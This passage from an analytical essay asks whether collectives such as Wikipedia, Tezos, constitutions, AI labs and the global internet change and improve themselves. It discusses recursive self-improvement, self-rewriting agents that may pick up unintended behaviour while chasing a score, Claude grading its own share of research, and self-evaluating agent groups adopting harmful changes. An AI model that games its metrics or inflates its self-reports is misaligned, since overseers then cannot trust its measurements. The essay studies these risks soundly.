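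Wikipedia has therefore clearly reached the third step. Its policy on making policies is itself a policy, so editors can change it by following the procedure it sets out. They could take the fourth step, but the best evidence that they have done so would be a change in how they work. Hwang and Shaw (2022), in *Rules and Rule-Making in the Five Largest Wikipedias*, studied 780 rule pages and found that editing of the rules surged in the early years, then slowed as activity shifted towards discussing them. The official policy still allows direct edits, so the editors seem to have changed how they make rules mostly through habit.

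It is harder to say how much the rules themselves change. In *The Evolution and Consequences of Peer Producing Wikipedia's Rules* (2017), Keegan and Fiesler analysed 725,000 revisions of 2,012 pages and found that editors were still making rules, but that the rules had become less flexible. In *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network* (2015), Heaberlin and DeDeo found that more than 80% of policies and guidelines already existed in March 2007, when the number of active editors peaked. Pages central to the network of links in 2001 were mostly still central in 2015 (a correlation of 0.87). They call this development highly conservative. However, editors can completely rewrite a page without changing its age or the links to it, so these figures are better evidence that the topics lasted than that the rules stayed the same.

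The Wikimedia Foundation, which owns the servers, can also impose policies for legal or technical reasons, though it rarely does. If the system's boundary includes only the editors, such a policy counts as redesign from outside. Hwang and Shaw found that the rules of five Wikipedia editions have grown apart even though the editions share an owner and software, so the Foundation probably doesn't write most of the rules.

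### A ledger whose users vote on its code

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. Tezos is a blockchain with a procedure for replacing its own rules built into its software. The people who vote are called bakers, and the weight of their votes depends on how much of the currency they have staked. The procedure has five periods, which *Canonical LST* (2026) says take about two and a half months in total:

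1. Bakers submit new versions of the code and select one.
2. They vote on whether to take it further.
3. They test and discuss it.
4. They vote on whether to adopt it.
5. Operators prepare their computers, and the network then switches to the new code automatically.

Both votes require a minimum turnout, or quorum, and 80% support. Suppose bakers with 600 of 1,000 staked tokens vote, 500 for and 100 against. Support is 83%, so the proposal passes if the quorum is 60% or lower.

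After each vote, the software recalculates the quorum from past turnout, so a turnout that is too low this year might be enough next year. The formula for the quorum stays the same. This is therefore only the second step, a system adjusting to experience under a fixed rule, and not a change in the rules for changing rules.

Tezos does appear to have reached the fourth step in another way, by changing its own procedure for making amendments. *Introduction to the Tezos Blockchain* (2019) describes a procedure with four periods, in which the new code ran on a separate test chain during the third and only a vote could trigger an amendment. *SoK* (2022), which reviews several blockchains, describes five periods. If the network followed its own rules, the bakers used the old procedure to replace it with the new one. They can't change everything this way, because the vote covers the protocol but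 not the "shell", the part of the software that handles communication between computers. *SoK* also criticises the procedure for having no way to respond faster in an emergency.

### Whether a rule can authorise its own replacement

Constitutions have done the same for much longer. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, found that 47 of the 50 US states had used their constitution's amendment clause to amend the clause itself. The federal clause has never been formally amended, so the federal constitution has reached the third step but arguably not the fourth.

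The Danish jurist and logician Alf Ross thought that such changes were logically impossible. Suppose that a constitution has a single amendment clause, which requires a two-thirds majority, and that parliament uses it to require three-quarters instead. The argument for the new clause is then:

1. An amendment is valid if and only if two-thirds approve it.
2. Two-thirds approved the new clause.
3. Therefore the new clause is valid, and an amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters approve it.

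An amendment with 70% support is valid according to the first line of the argument but not according to the third, and a sound argument can't have a conclusion that contradicts one of its premises. One reply is that the two clauses are never in force at the same time. Ross answered that this prevents a conflict between two laws, but the argument still derives a rule from another rule that contradicts it.

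Suber accepts that there is a contradiction but denies that it makes the change unlawful. He thinks a law is valid because of power and social practice, not because it follows logically from an earlier law. He also points out that if the highest rule of change couldn't be used on itself, nobody could ever lawfully change it. This seems right, and the puzzle matters even less when judging whether a system modifies itself. Ross asks what justifies the new clause, but an observer only needs to know whether an amendment with 70% support now fails.

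Some constitutional provisions forbid their own repeal. If a provision only forbids changes to some rule R, lawmakers can repeal the provision first and then change R. Suber, in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*, gives an example of wording that closes this loophole: "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended". He argues that even such rules can change, and that courts typically approve the changes. A rule's wording alone therefore doesn't show that the rule is permanent.

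Software can have stronger protection, because a program can't rewrite code it can't reach. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a self-improving system a part it can't modify, which can evaluate and stop the rest. The people who run the system could still change that part.

### What has to survive the change

When a system can replace even its rules of change, it may be unclear whether the result is still the same system. One test is whether each version came about through the previous version's procedure for change. This distinguishes a constitutional amendment from a revolution, but it can't be the only test. Suber notes that if every lawful change needed an earlier and higher law to authorise it, no legal system could ever have begun.

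The right answer also depends on why we are asking. A vote in Tezos can replace the method its computers use to agree on the contents of the ledger. Someone who owns the currency will probably consider it the same ledger as long as their balance is unchanged, while an engineer who maintains the software might not. As with a merger of two airlines, the observer should decide beforehand what has to stay the same for the system to count as the same one.

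The Gödel machine can change its utility function only if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one. A machine rewarded for correct translations could switch to a simpler goal, such as matching a dictionary, if it proved that this would produce more correct translations over its lifetime. The proof has to take later rewrites into account, so the machine can't drift to a different goal through a series of changes that each look harmless. This rule protects the machine's abilities less than its goals. If repeating one simple action forever earns the highest reward, the machine may delete its proof searcher and never modify itself again.

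The DGM has no such guarantee. The researchers chose the benchmark, and the agents only had to keep their ability to edit code. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour but warned that changes made only to raise the score could introduce unintended behaviour.

A collective's goals can also change while its written rules stay the same. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) describes how a group of right-wing administrators took control of the Croatian Wikipedia, which lacked the rules that limit administrators' power on the English one. After their removal, the remaining editors began to write such rules. Someone who read only the rule pages could have missed both the takeover and its end. An observer can test whether a goal has survived by calculating the MEG score for the same utility function in similar situations before and after the change.

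### Mistaking other changes for self-modification

A café chain that opens 50 branches from the same manual has grown without changing its rules. Counting Wikipedia's pages about norms can also make growth look like rule change. Heaberlin and DeDeo found 1,976 of these pages, but only 169 were policies or guidelines. Most of the others were essays, which give advice that nobody has to follow. We can calculate from their figures that editors added more than 1,200 of the other pages after March 2007, but fewer than 34 of the policies and guidelines. Most of the rule-making therefore happened before then, but someone who counted every page would conclude that most of it happened later.

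Observers can also easily credit a whole group with one member's work. Tezos' *Protocol Proposals* explains that one team of developers submits a new version of the protocol every three to four months, although others can submit their own. If the team is inside the system's boundary, its work counts as self-modification, but that alone doesn't show that the network as a whole decided anything. The vote must also affect which proposals are adopted. A rejected proposal would be good evidence that it does, as would one that the developers withdrew because they expected to lose.

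Shaw and Hill report in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* that many projects like Wikipedia have entrenched leaders and deep inequalities, so an open procedure doesn't guarantee that many people take part in the decisions. The observer should find out who could have stopped the change.

The opposite mistake is to miss a change because nobody wrote it down. Suber points out in *Preliminaries* that courts can change what a constitution means in practice without altering a word of it. New Wikipedia policies mostly record what experienced editors already do. Hannah Clover, an editor quoted by Adair, welcomed the 2026 rule on AI but said text from language models had been "really frowned upon for a while".

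The date on a rule can therefore be misleading. Suppose editors removed 30% of the AI-generated passages they found in 2024, 85% in 2025 and 86% after the ban. Their practice would have changed in 2025, and an observer who looked only at the policy page would date the change a year too late. If the figure had stayed at 30% after the ban, the editors would have changed the policy page but not their practice.

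## Measuring whether the changes are improvements

To call a change an improvement, we have to measure the system in the same way before and after, on cases of the same difficulty. Suppose a hospital changes its admission procedure, and the average wait in its emergency room falls from 40 minutes to 25. If the staff used to start the clock when a patient walked in and now start it after registration, patients may be waiting as long as ever. Similarly, an encyclopedia may remove insults faster than last year only because this year's insults are easier to spot.

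A change also can't be judged on the cases used to pick it. Suppose a programming agent writes 80 new versions of itself, each able to solve half of all tasks, and keeps the one that scores best on a set of 10. There is a 99% chance that the winner solves at least 8 of the 10 by luck. On new tasks it will solve about half, as its parent did.

A real improvement doesn't always lead to more. Improvements compound only if each gain raises the rate of further gains. For example, some compilers, the programs that translate other programs into a form a computer can run, also make those programs faster. Such a compiler may become 50% faster by compiling itself, but doing so again changes nothing, because a faster compiler isn't better at finding ways to speed programs up.

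### When gains speed up further gains

A simple equation describes how strong this feedback is:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=cA^{r}.$$

$A$ is the system's ability on the chosen yardstick, $dA/dt$ is how fast it is rising, $c$ sets the initial speed, and $r$ is how strongly present ability affects further progress. If $r$ is 0, a better system improves no faster than a worse one. If $r$ is 1, doubling the ability doubles the speed of improvement, which gives exponential growth. With $A = 1$ at the start and $c = 0.1$, the results are:

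| | Time 2 | Time 5 | Time 9 | Time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r = 0.5$ | 1.21 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| $r = 1$ | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| $r = 2$ | 1.25 | 2.00 | 10.00 | Has grown without limit |

Nothing real grows without limit, so the last entry means that something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of electricity, will stop the growth before time 10.

At time 2 the three systems are almost identical, and a small measurement error would hide their differences. So someone who has watched a company improve for a short while can't tell from its scores whether the improvement will slow down or speed up. Changing the ability and seeing how the speed of improvement responds is more informative. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment came close to this. When the original agent had to make all the modifications, progress soon tapered off, so part of the later progress must have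 come from agents that had become better at modifying agents.

The value of $r$ also depends on the scale. If a quantity doubles every two years, it grows exponentially but the number of doublings grows linearly, so the same history gives $r = 1$ for the quantity and $r = 0$ for the number of doublings. Runaway growth, in which a quantity becomes infinite in a finite time, shows up on both scales because the quantity must double infinitely many times. A percentage score would not show it, because the score can't go above 100.

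### Eighteen times as many researchers

Research as a whole is probably the largest system that works on its own methods. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. In many industries, products and firms, they found that the number of researchers was rising while their productivity was falling sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips every two years. Maintaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the paper, reports that research productivity in the chip industry fell by about 6.8% a year. At that rate, the number of researchers needed for each doubling rises 18-fold in a little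 over 40 years.

We can roughly estimate $r$ from these figures. Doubling every two years for 42 years makes 21 doublings, so density increased about two-million-fold. The number of researchers needed to keep the percentage growth steady rose about 18-fold, which is roughly the fifth root of two million, or density to the power 0.2. With a fixed number of researchers, $r$ would therefore have been $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$.

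With $r = 0.8$, progress doesn't run away, but it slows only gradually. If growth starts at 10% a year, it will still be 2.5% a year after a thousandfold improvement. Chip density kept growing exponentially because, according to Bloom and colleagues, large increases in research effort offset the declining productivity of research.

The main dispute is about what counts as equal progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds about 32 million times as much density as the first did. If that doubling takes 18 times as many researchers, then measured by density added, each one is nearly two million times as productive as a researcher in the early 1970s.

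Both descriptions are correct, and they fit the same $r$. When $r$ is between 0 and 1, a fixed team's yearly gains grow in absolute terms but shrink in percentage terms. The objection is a good one to the phrase "harder to find", which suggests that researchers are achieving less. It doesn't support the idea that chip research speeds itself up enough to cause runaway growth, because that would require $r$ to be above 1.

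However, this calculation assumes that researchers are people, whose number doesn't depend on the chips. If the researchers are programs that run on the chips, better chips also bring more researchers, and we have to add that effect to $r$. If the number of researchers grows in proportion to $A$, the total becomes 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. Growth runs away even if the number of researchers rises much more slowly than that, as long as it rises faster than $A^{0.2}$. This holds even if the researchers partly duplicate each other's work, but it may not hold if they also need something that chips can't supply, such as a new factory for each experiment.

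### Whether Engelbart's team could have run away

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about runaway improvement in a series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which develops a set of tools that help improve each other and keeps the best versions for itself. Once its tools are good enough, it enters and dominates most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

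Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose three levels of activity describe an organisation that works on its own ability to improve. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. The team was as well placed as any group to improve faster than the rest of the world. But its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at making tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

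Hanson's strongest argument is that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson doubted that it would have helped Engelbart much to travel forward in time and see a demonstration of modern software. Tools often help improve other tools, but by Hanson's count no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Anyone who expects a small team of AI systems to improve itself at a runaway pace should explain why it would do better than UberTool.

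Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's programme wasn't recursive enough. A word processor saves people from retyping pages, but it doesn't improve the brain, which does the hard part of writing. If Engelbart overestimated typing's share of the work by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20% would really be 2%. The team also got most of its progress from outside. If a group produces 1% of the progress it uses and becomes 50% better at producing it, its total progress rises by only 0.5%.

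Yudkowsky compares this to someone who buys a bond and spends the interest every year. The bond raises the person's income once, but their wealth grows exponentially only if they put the interest into more bonds. To find out which of these a system resembles, Yudkowsky suggests imagining that Intel's engineers get computers from ten years in the future, without any of the knowledge that went into them, and estimating how much faster they would design chips. Yudkowsky guessed that the time per doubling would drop from 18 months to about 17.

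Suppose the engineers are programs running on the chips they design. The first doubling of chip speed takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months, and the one after that takes 4.5. The doublings total less than 36 months, however many there are. Yudkowsky didn't consider this realistic, and noted that physical limits would intervene. But it is the strongest argument on this side, because it shows how much the pace of progress depends on whether faster chips also speed up the researchers or only their equipment.

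Hanson replied that the model left out things that even the simplest economic models of growth include, and that factors that reinforce each other needn't lead to accelerating growth. Hanson also asked where a small influence ends and a tremendous one begins. That was a fair request for a number, and $r$ is one way to supply it. In the later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky calls returns on cognitive reinvestment the key issue, which is much the same question.

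They also disagreed about what the growth of civilisation shows. Yudkowsky thought that humanity was already in a runaway process compared with the rest of the living world, though it doesn't look fast from inside. According to *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, he also held that a process applied to itself should either flatline or explode, and was extremely unlikely to progress at a human pace. The equation only partly supports this. Steady exponential growth requires $r$ to be exactly 1, but growth with $r = 0.8$ looks fairly steady for a long time, and adding researchers can keep it steady for longer.

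The evidence since 2008 favours Hanson on how progress happens. Bloom and colleagues' figures cover a period when chip designers got vastly better computers, yet each designer produced fewer doublings. This also fits Yudkowsky's guess about Intel. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen about threefold a year. Most of this came from many small changes, and little from breakthroughs. But Yudkowsky's main claim was about what happens once programs do the research. AI companies are beginning to test that claim, which chip history from 1971 can't do.

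### An AI company that works on its own tools

Anthropic is a collective of people and programs whose main product, the AI model Claude, does a growing share of the company's work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's filing before its public share sale as a plan for "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

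LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported that the October 2026 filing put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at about 90%. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) adds that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

A month earlier, Anthropic had published a broader figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes to track how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In August 2026 Claude "led" about 26% of this research and development, up from under 1% in February. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

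IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records, chat messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and programs had carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude graded the result on a scale from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for work done entirely by AI. At level 4, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

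The product is therefore grading its own contribution. The grades may still be right, but the border between two levels matters. Over 90% of the work was rated as collaboration between people and AI or higher, so at least 64% sat just below "led". If a slightly more generous grader moved a tenth of that work up a level, the "led" share would rise from 26% to about 32% with no change in how anyone worked. To compare February with August, the same version of the grader should rate both months, and people should check a random sample without knowing which month each item came from. A small change in generosity still couldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, so it's fairly safe to say that the share rose.

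Outsiders can only partly check whether the changes are improvements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that public evidence on such automation comes almost entirely from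 what companies choose to release.

### More activity than output

A company can write 45 times as much code without moving 45 times as fast. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, says that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part used to take. If a fraction $p$ of the work becomes $k$ times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/k}.$$

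If writing code takes 40% of the time on a research project and becomes 45 times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.6 times as fast, because the other 60% takes as long as before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this effect at Anthropic in June 2026, when human code review had become the bottleneck.

The extra code may also be less valuable. In 2025, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guessed that engineers might not even become twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of the code, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Redwood's later *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. If the observed gain was fourfold, Anthropic's estimate implies a gain of about 40-fold, while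 Redwood guesses that people working five times as fast would be enough. The two estimates may be closer than they look. By Amdahl's law, a 40-fold speed-up doubles the overall pace if it applies to 51% of the work, and a fivefold one does so if it applies to 63%. Nobody has measured that share precisely enough to say who is right.

Studies outside the company had similar results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30% (reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that the bottleneck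 in research is moving to later stages, such as testing.

The choice of yardstick therefore decides the verdict:

| Yardstick | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code that Claude wrote | About 90% | Whether the code was worth writing |
| Code per Anthropic engineer | Over 45 times the 2024 level | Whether projects finished sooner |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude led | About 26% | Whether the research went faster |
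| Software releases in the study by Demirer and colleagues | Up 30% | Whether people use the releases |
| Downloads in the same study | No matching rise | Whether existing users got better software |

None of these gives a value for $r$. A better test would be to time equal steps on a fixed measure, such as each halving of the computing power needed to reach a given score, and adjust for the company's spending. If one halving takes eight months and the next takes six, but the company also raised its research spending by a third, the extra money alone could explain the difference.

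Much of the progress in AI also comes from outside any one company. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power effectively available for AI grows about tenfold a year. Better hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, larger investments 2.5 and better algorithms 3. An AI company that buys its chips can take credit only for its share of the better algorithms and for the investment its own earnings paid for. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, so the company's self-improvement depends on many suppliers. Yudkowsky thought a similar position had held Engelbart back. Mowshowitz also describes the company's models as doing poorly against those of its rivals in the third quarter of 2026, which one would not expect if its private tools had let it pull ahead.

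### Groups of agents that improve themselves

A group of AI agents could in principle compound its gains even if no single agent improved. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways for AI to improve itself recursively. It can design better AI systems, produce data that later systems learn from, or divide its work so that specialised agents use fewer resources. They call the third way cooperative. Their example from human history is that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for food.

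Adding agents to a team isn't enough for this, because communication uses up more of the budget as the team grows. The specialists have to free up resources that the group then spends on further specialisation. Suppose 100 agents divide their work better and save enough computing to run 10 more. If the 110 agents find new specialities that save enough for 11 more, and so on, the group grows by 10% each round and $r$ is 1. If each round instead saves half as much as the one before, the additions are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the group never exceeds 120.

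We don't know which of these is more realistic. Genewein and colleagues say that today's agents often specialise only superficially, for example by getting different instructions, and that groups of them gain mostly by working in parallel. Gains from parallel work don't compound by themselves.

Genewein and colleagues have a stronger argument about the falling productivity of research. Training more human researchers is expensive and takes years, but a company could run 18 times as many artificial ones within hours by taking computing power from other uses. If its computing power grew tenfold a year, it could keep that many running permanently after about 15 months. They conclude that the growing difficulty of research may slow progress only slightly. This is right for the part of research that consists of thinking. But they accept that artificial researchers would still have to wait for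 the results of experiments, especially physical ones. If experiments are what limits progress, having 18 times as many researchers will mostly increase the number of experiments waiting to be run.

The group would also need to know which of its changes were improvements. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and warn that self-improvement could stall or degenerate if tests don't improve as quickly as the systems they measure. Suppose a group adopts every change its own evaluators approve, and 10% of proposed changes help while the rest do harm. If the evaluators approve 90% of the good changes and 10% of the bad ones, they will pass 9 good changes and 9 bad ones out of every 100 proposals, so half of the adopted changes will make the group worse. Doubling the number of proposals would double both the good and the bad changes adopted.

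## Judging the global network of people and computers

The boldest claims about collectives concern the largest one, all of the world's people together with their computers and networks. People who say that this system thinks or wants something draw on a tradition much older than the internet.

### Where the idea came from

In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen traces the idea to people who compared society to an organism, people who wanted to gather all knowledge in one place, and people who expected a higher consciousness to emerge.

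The comparison with an organism goes back at least to Aristotle, and the powerful have often used it to their advantage. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa told discontented plebeians that the hands should not rebel against the other organs, because the whole body would die. In the nineteenth century the philosopher Herbert Spencer argued that society, like an animal, grows more complex and makes its parts more dependent on each other. But he saw an important difference in that an animal's brain does the feeling for the rest of its body, whereas consciousness in a society is spread among all the members.

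People who wanted to collect knowledge imagined something more like a memory. In 1935 the Belgian Paul Otlet, a founder of information science, described machinery that would record everything in the universe as it happened, so that anyone could read about it on a screen from an armchair. In 1938 H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopedia that a large staff would keep up to date. He expected it to lead to world peace. Wikipedia is fairly close to the encyclopedia he proposed.

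Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, expected thought to enclose the Earth in "a single thinking envelope". The Vatican suppressed these views, and his main works appeared only after his death in 1955. The physicist Peter Russell coined the term "global brain" in 1982. Some supporters argued that a new level of organisation was due because a brain has 10 billion neurons and the world would soon have almost 10 billion people. Heylighen rejects this as a coarse analogy and notes that the brain has closer to 100 billion neurons.

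### The argument in its strongest form

Heylighen's own version is stronger because it replaces the analogies with mechanisms that an observer can look for, such as the passing on of problems. In *Mind outside Brain*, Heylighen and Beigi (2018) define a challenge as a situation that leads an agent to act because acting would benefit it. An agent that can deal with only part of a challenge does that part and passes on the rest.

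In their example, John takes a call from a client and recognises the kind of request, but knows nothing more about such requests. He passes it to Ann, who sees that a crucial part of it falls in Barbara's field. Barbara identifies the problem, Tom recommends a remedy and Jane carries it out. Nobody in the firm knew that this request called for this remedy, yet the firm handled it correctly. If Barbara is working in a different office and Ann can't reach her by phone, the firm can't answer the client, although everyone knows as much as before. Some of the firm's knowledge therefore lies in who can reach whom. *Challenge Propagation* extends this to a theory of the global brain, in which people and machines solve problems that are too complex for any one of them.

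Another mechanism is the learning rule that Bollen and Heylighen applied to web pages, which strengthens links through use and so gives the network a kind of memory. A process called spreading activation would let the network answer questions from that memory. A program activates the pages that match a question and passes the activation along their links in proportion to each link's strength. Suppose "building", "work" and "paper" each link to "office" with strength 0.4, and to "house", "salary" and "newspaper" respectively with strength 0.6. Each word alone activates "office" less than the other page it links to, but together they give "office" 1.2 and the other three pages 0.6 each. According to a draft of Heylighen's *The Global Superorganism*, the prototype answered "office" to these three words.

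The draft also describes the market as a control system that nobody controls. A small shortage raises the price, producers respond by making more, and the price falls again. The system's goal is to satisfy the combined demand of all consumers.

Finally, separate systems can come under shared control, as single cells did when they evolved into animals and plants. The computer scientist Valentin Turchin called this a metasystem transition. Such transitions are rare because free riders can exploit a cooperative group. Heylighen and the social scientist Donald Campbell suggested that shared norms solve this problem, since groups press minorities to conform and a free rider is usually alone. The evolutionary theorist John Stewart added that even selfish rulers may come to suppress cheating, because a warlord who takes over a community to exploit it will lose it to rivals unless it thrives. Still,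 Heylighen concludes that humanity is not yet a superorganism.

The argument needs at least five premises, four of which are empirical:

- **Problems usually reach someone who can solve them.** An observer could post questions with known answers and record how many get a correct reply.
- **Links gain strength when they help people.** This is doubtful for any site that counts clicks, because a misleading headline also gets clicks.
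- **Global society produces most of what it needs to keep itself going.** This is largely true, although it still runs on fuels that plants produced millions of years ago.
- **Norms and institutions can restrain free riders worldwide.** This is the least certain of the four. A country that keeps burning coal benefits when other countries stop.
- **If a system returns to a state after disturbances, that state is one of its goals.** This is a definition, so no observation can confirm it.

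Whether the global network has goals or desires depends largely on how those terms are defined. Heylighen and Beigi apply "desire" so widely that a ball rolling down a hill "desires" to be at the bottom, and they accept that no formal criterion separates the systems that merit such descriptions from those that don't. Saying that the internet has desires in this sense therefore tells us little about it. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) more strictly defines a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, roughly a state that a system returns to and needs a constant supply of energy to maintain. This excludes a ball at rest in a bowl, but it seems to include a candle flame, which recovers from a light puff of air.

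### Heylighen's predictions and the world of 2026

In the published version of *The Global Superorganism* (2007), Heylighen ventured that most of the paper's predictions would come true within 10 to 20 years, so by 2027. The draft, whose latest references are from 2000, gave the same 10 to 20 years, so the deadline had already moved by about seven years. Some of the predictions, such as greater efficiency and more global integration, are too general to be very informative. Heylighen concedes that a weaker theory of globalisation would predict most of these too, and defends the comparison with an organism by pointing to specific predictions that such a theory would not make.

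One is an automated distribution network, the equivalent of a bloodstream. In dense cities, containers would travel through tunnels from warehouses to the basements of people's homes, and the Netherlands was already testing prototypes. No large city has such a network yet in 2026, but Heylighen was right about the trend, because much of the journey has become automatic. Customers can order and pay without speaking to anyone, and Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in July 2025. A person usually still drives the van to the customer's street and carries the parcel to the door.

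The prediction of a computer immune system has done better. Security software can now learn what normal activity on a computer looks like and isolate a machine that behaves strangely. However, each company and government protects its own machines, and some governments break into other governments' machines. An immune system has to tell the body's own cells from invaders, but the network as a whole has no agreed list of invaders. Shared protection can also cause harm, as an immune system does when it attacks the body it protects. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. I think it would be generous to call this prediction half right. It also doesn't need a theory of superorganisms, because people whose computers catch viruses will pay for protection.

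A web that learns associations from its users largely exists in the form of recommendations. But most of this learning happens inside separate sites, whose owners decide what it is for.

Heylighen also expected a global consensus on values and standards. He thought the world was unlikely to split into rival blocs because a country that breaks away loses access to goods and technology, global communication makes people converge on whatever they encounter most often, and people everywhere already share basic values such as health, honesty and safety. The political scientist Ronfeldt (2025), in *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, replies that global communication has not made people converge in this way, and that disagreement over which values are universal has grown as China has become more powerful. Ronfeldt thinks competing superorganisms have become more likely.

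Ronfeldt offers no data, but examples are easy to find. China blocked every language edition of Wikipedia in 2019. Countries still disagree about the death penalty, which was Heylighen's example of a conflict over values. Even the English and German Wikipedias, which share an owner and software, have chosen different rules for AI-generated text. Standards have converged more than values have. Computers worldwide use the same internet protocols. The euro, which Heylighen mentioned because some countries refused to join it, grew from 13 member countries in 2007 to 21 in 2026. But the United Kingdom left the European Union in 2020.

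Heylighen's rule is that one failed prediction is a reason to think harder and several are a reason to abandon the model. The predictions of tunnels and of a consensus on values have failed so far, and only parts of the predicted immune system exist. Heylighen didn't specify how many failures count as several, and the deadline is a year away. But the specific predictions were supposed to show what the comparison with an organism adds, and so far they have been less accurate than the general ones.

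### The seven tests

| Test | Verdict | Main reason | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Global society passes, the internet with its users doesn't | The internet and the rest of the economy keep each other going | Which services stop, and how soon, when a region loses its connection |
| Integration | Likely for large parts, unknown for the whole | Phi rose on one internet link, but nobody has measured the whole | Traffic on many links before and after breaks |
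| Goal | Not shown | No proposed goal has beaten rival explanations in a fair test | Responses to disturbances, predicted in advance |
| One agent or many | Fails on present evidence | Models with rival states and firms explain more | A forecasting contest between one-agent and many-agent models |
| Capability | Strong on some tasks, no general score | There is only one such network to test | Yearly scores on comparable questions |
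| Self-modification | Passes | People inside the boundary rewrite its rules | Records of who could have stopped each change |
| Improvement | Depends on the measure | Communication is cheaper, but research productivity has fallen | The same measures every year, including measures of harm |

Heylighen argues that only global society as a whole is properly closed, because every country and company depends on others. The atmosphere and the ground serve as its boundary, as a borrowed shell does for a hermit crab. The dependence rule of Barandiaran and colleagues also supports a wide boundary. Power stations need the internet to coordinate the grid and the internet needs power stations, so they belong to one system, along with the farms that feed the engineers. This wide boundary makes the test for self-modification less informative, because almost every change comes from inside.

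It is also a problem for phi, which depends on the weakest cut. North Korea's domestic network has very little contact with the rest of the world, so cutting the global network there would give a phi close to 0. An observer could leave North Korea out, but the verdict would then apply to a smaller system than the one in the claim.

The network most clearly fails the test of acting as a single agent. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China. A single agent that wanted more computing power would have no obvious reason to keep its best chips from some of its own data centres. Treating the two governments as rivals explains both the restrictions and China's efforts to make its own chips.

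The network also lacks a coherent set of judgments. Someone who searches it to find out which country owns a disputed island will find both answers, each supported by maps. There are narrow exceptions, such as the official list of top-level domains (.org, .jp and so on), which nearly all computers use.

Self-modification is the easiest test for the network to pass. In 2011 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's standards, changed its rules for changing rules by cutting the stages in its standards process from three to two. But most internet users have never heard of the organisation, so the change is poor evidence that the network as a whole decided anything.

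In *Return to Eden*, Heylighen (2013) expects superhuman intelligence to be spread across all people and devices on the internet rather than concentrated in a single AI system. Even if he is right, the network could be extremely capable without having goals or judgments of its own.

### An agent or a medium

A telephone network can carry the orders of both armies in a war without having either army's goals. The internet may be a medium in the same sense. It carries campaigns for and against vaccines, and the goals belong to the people behind each campaign.

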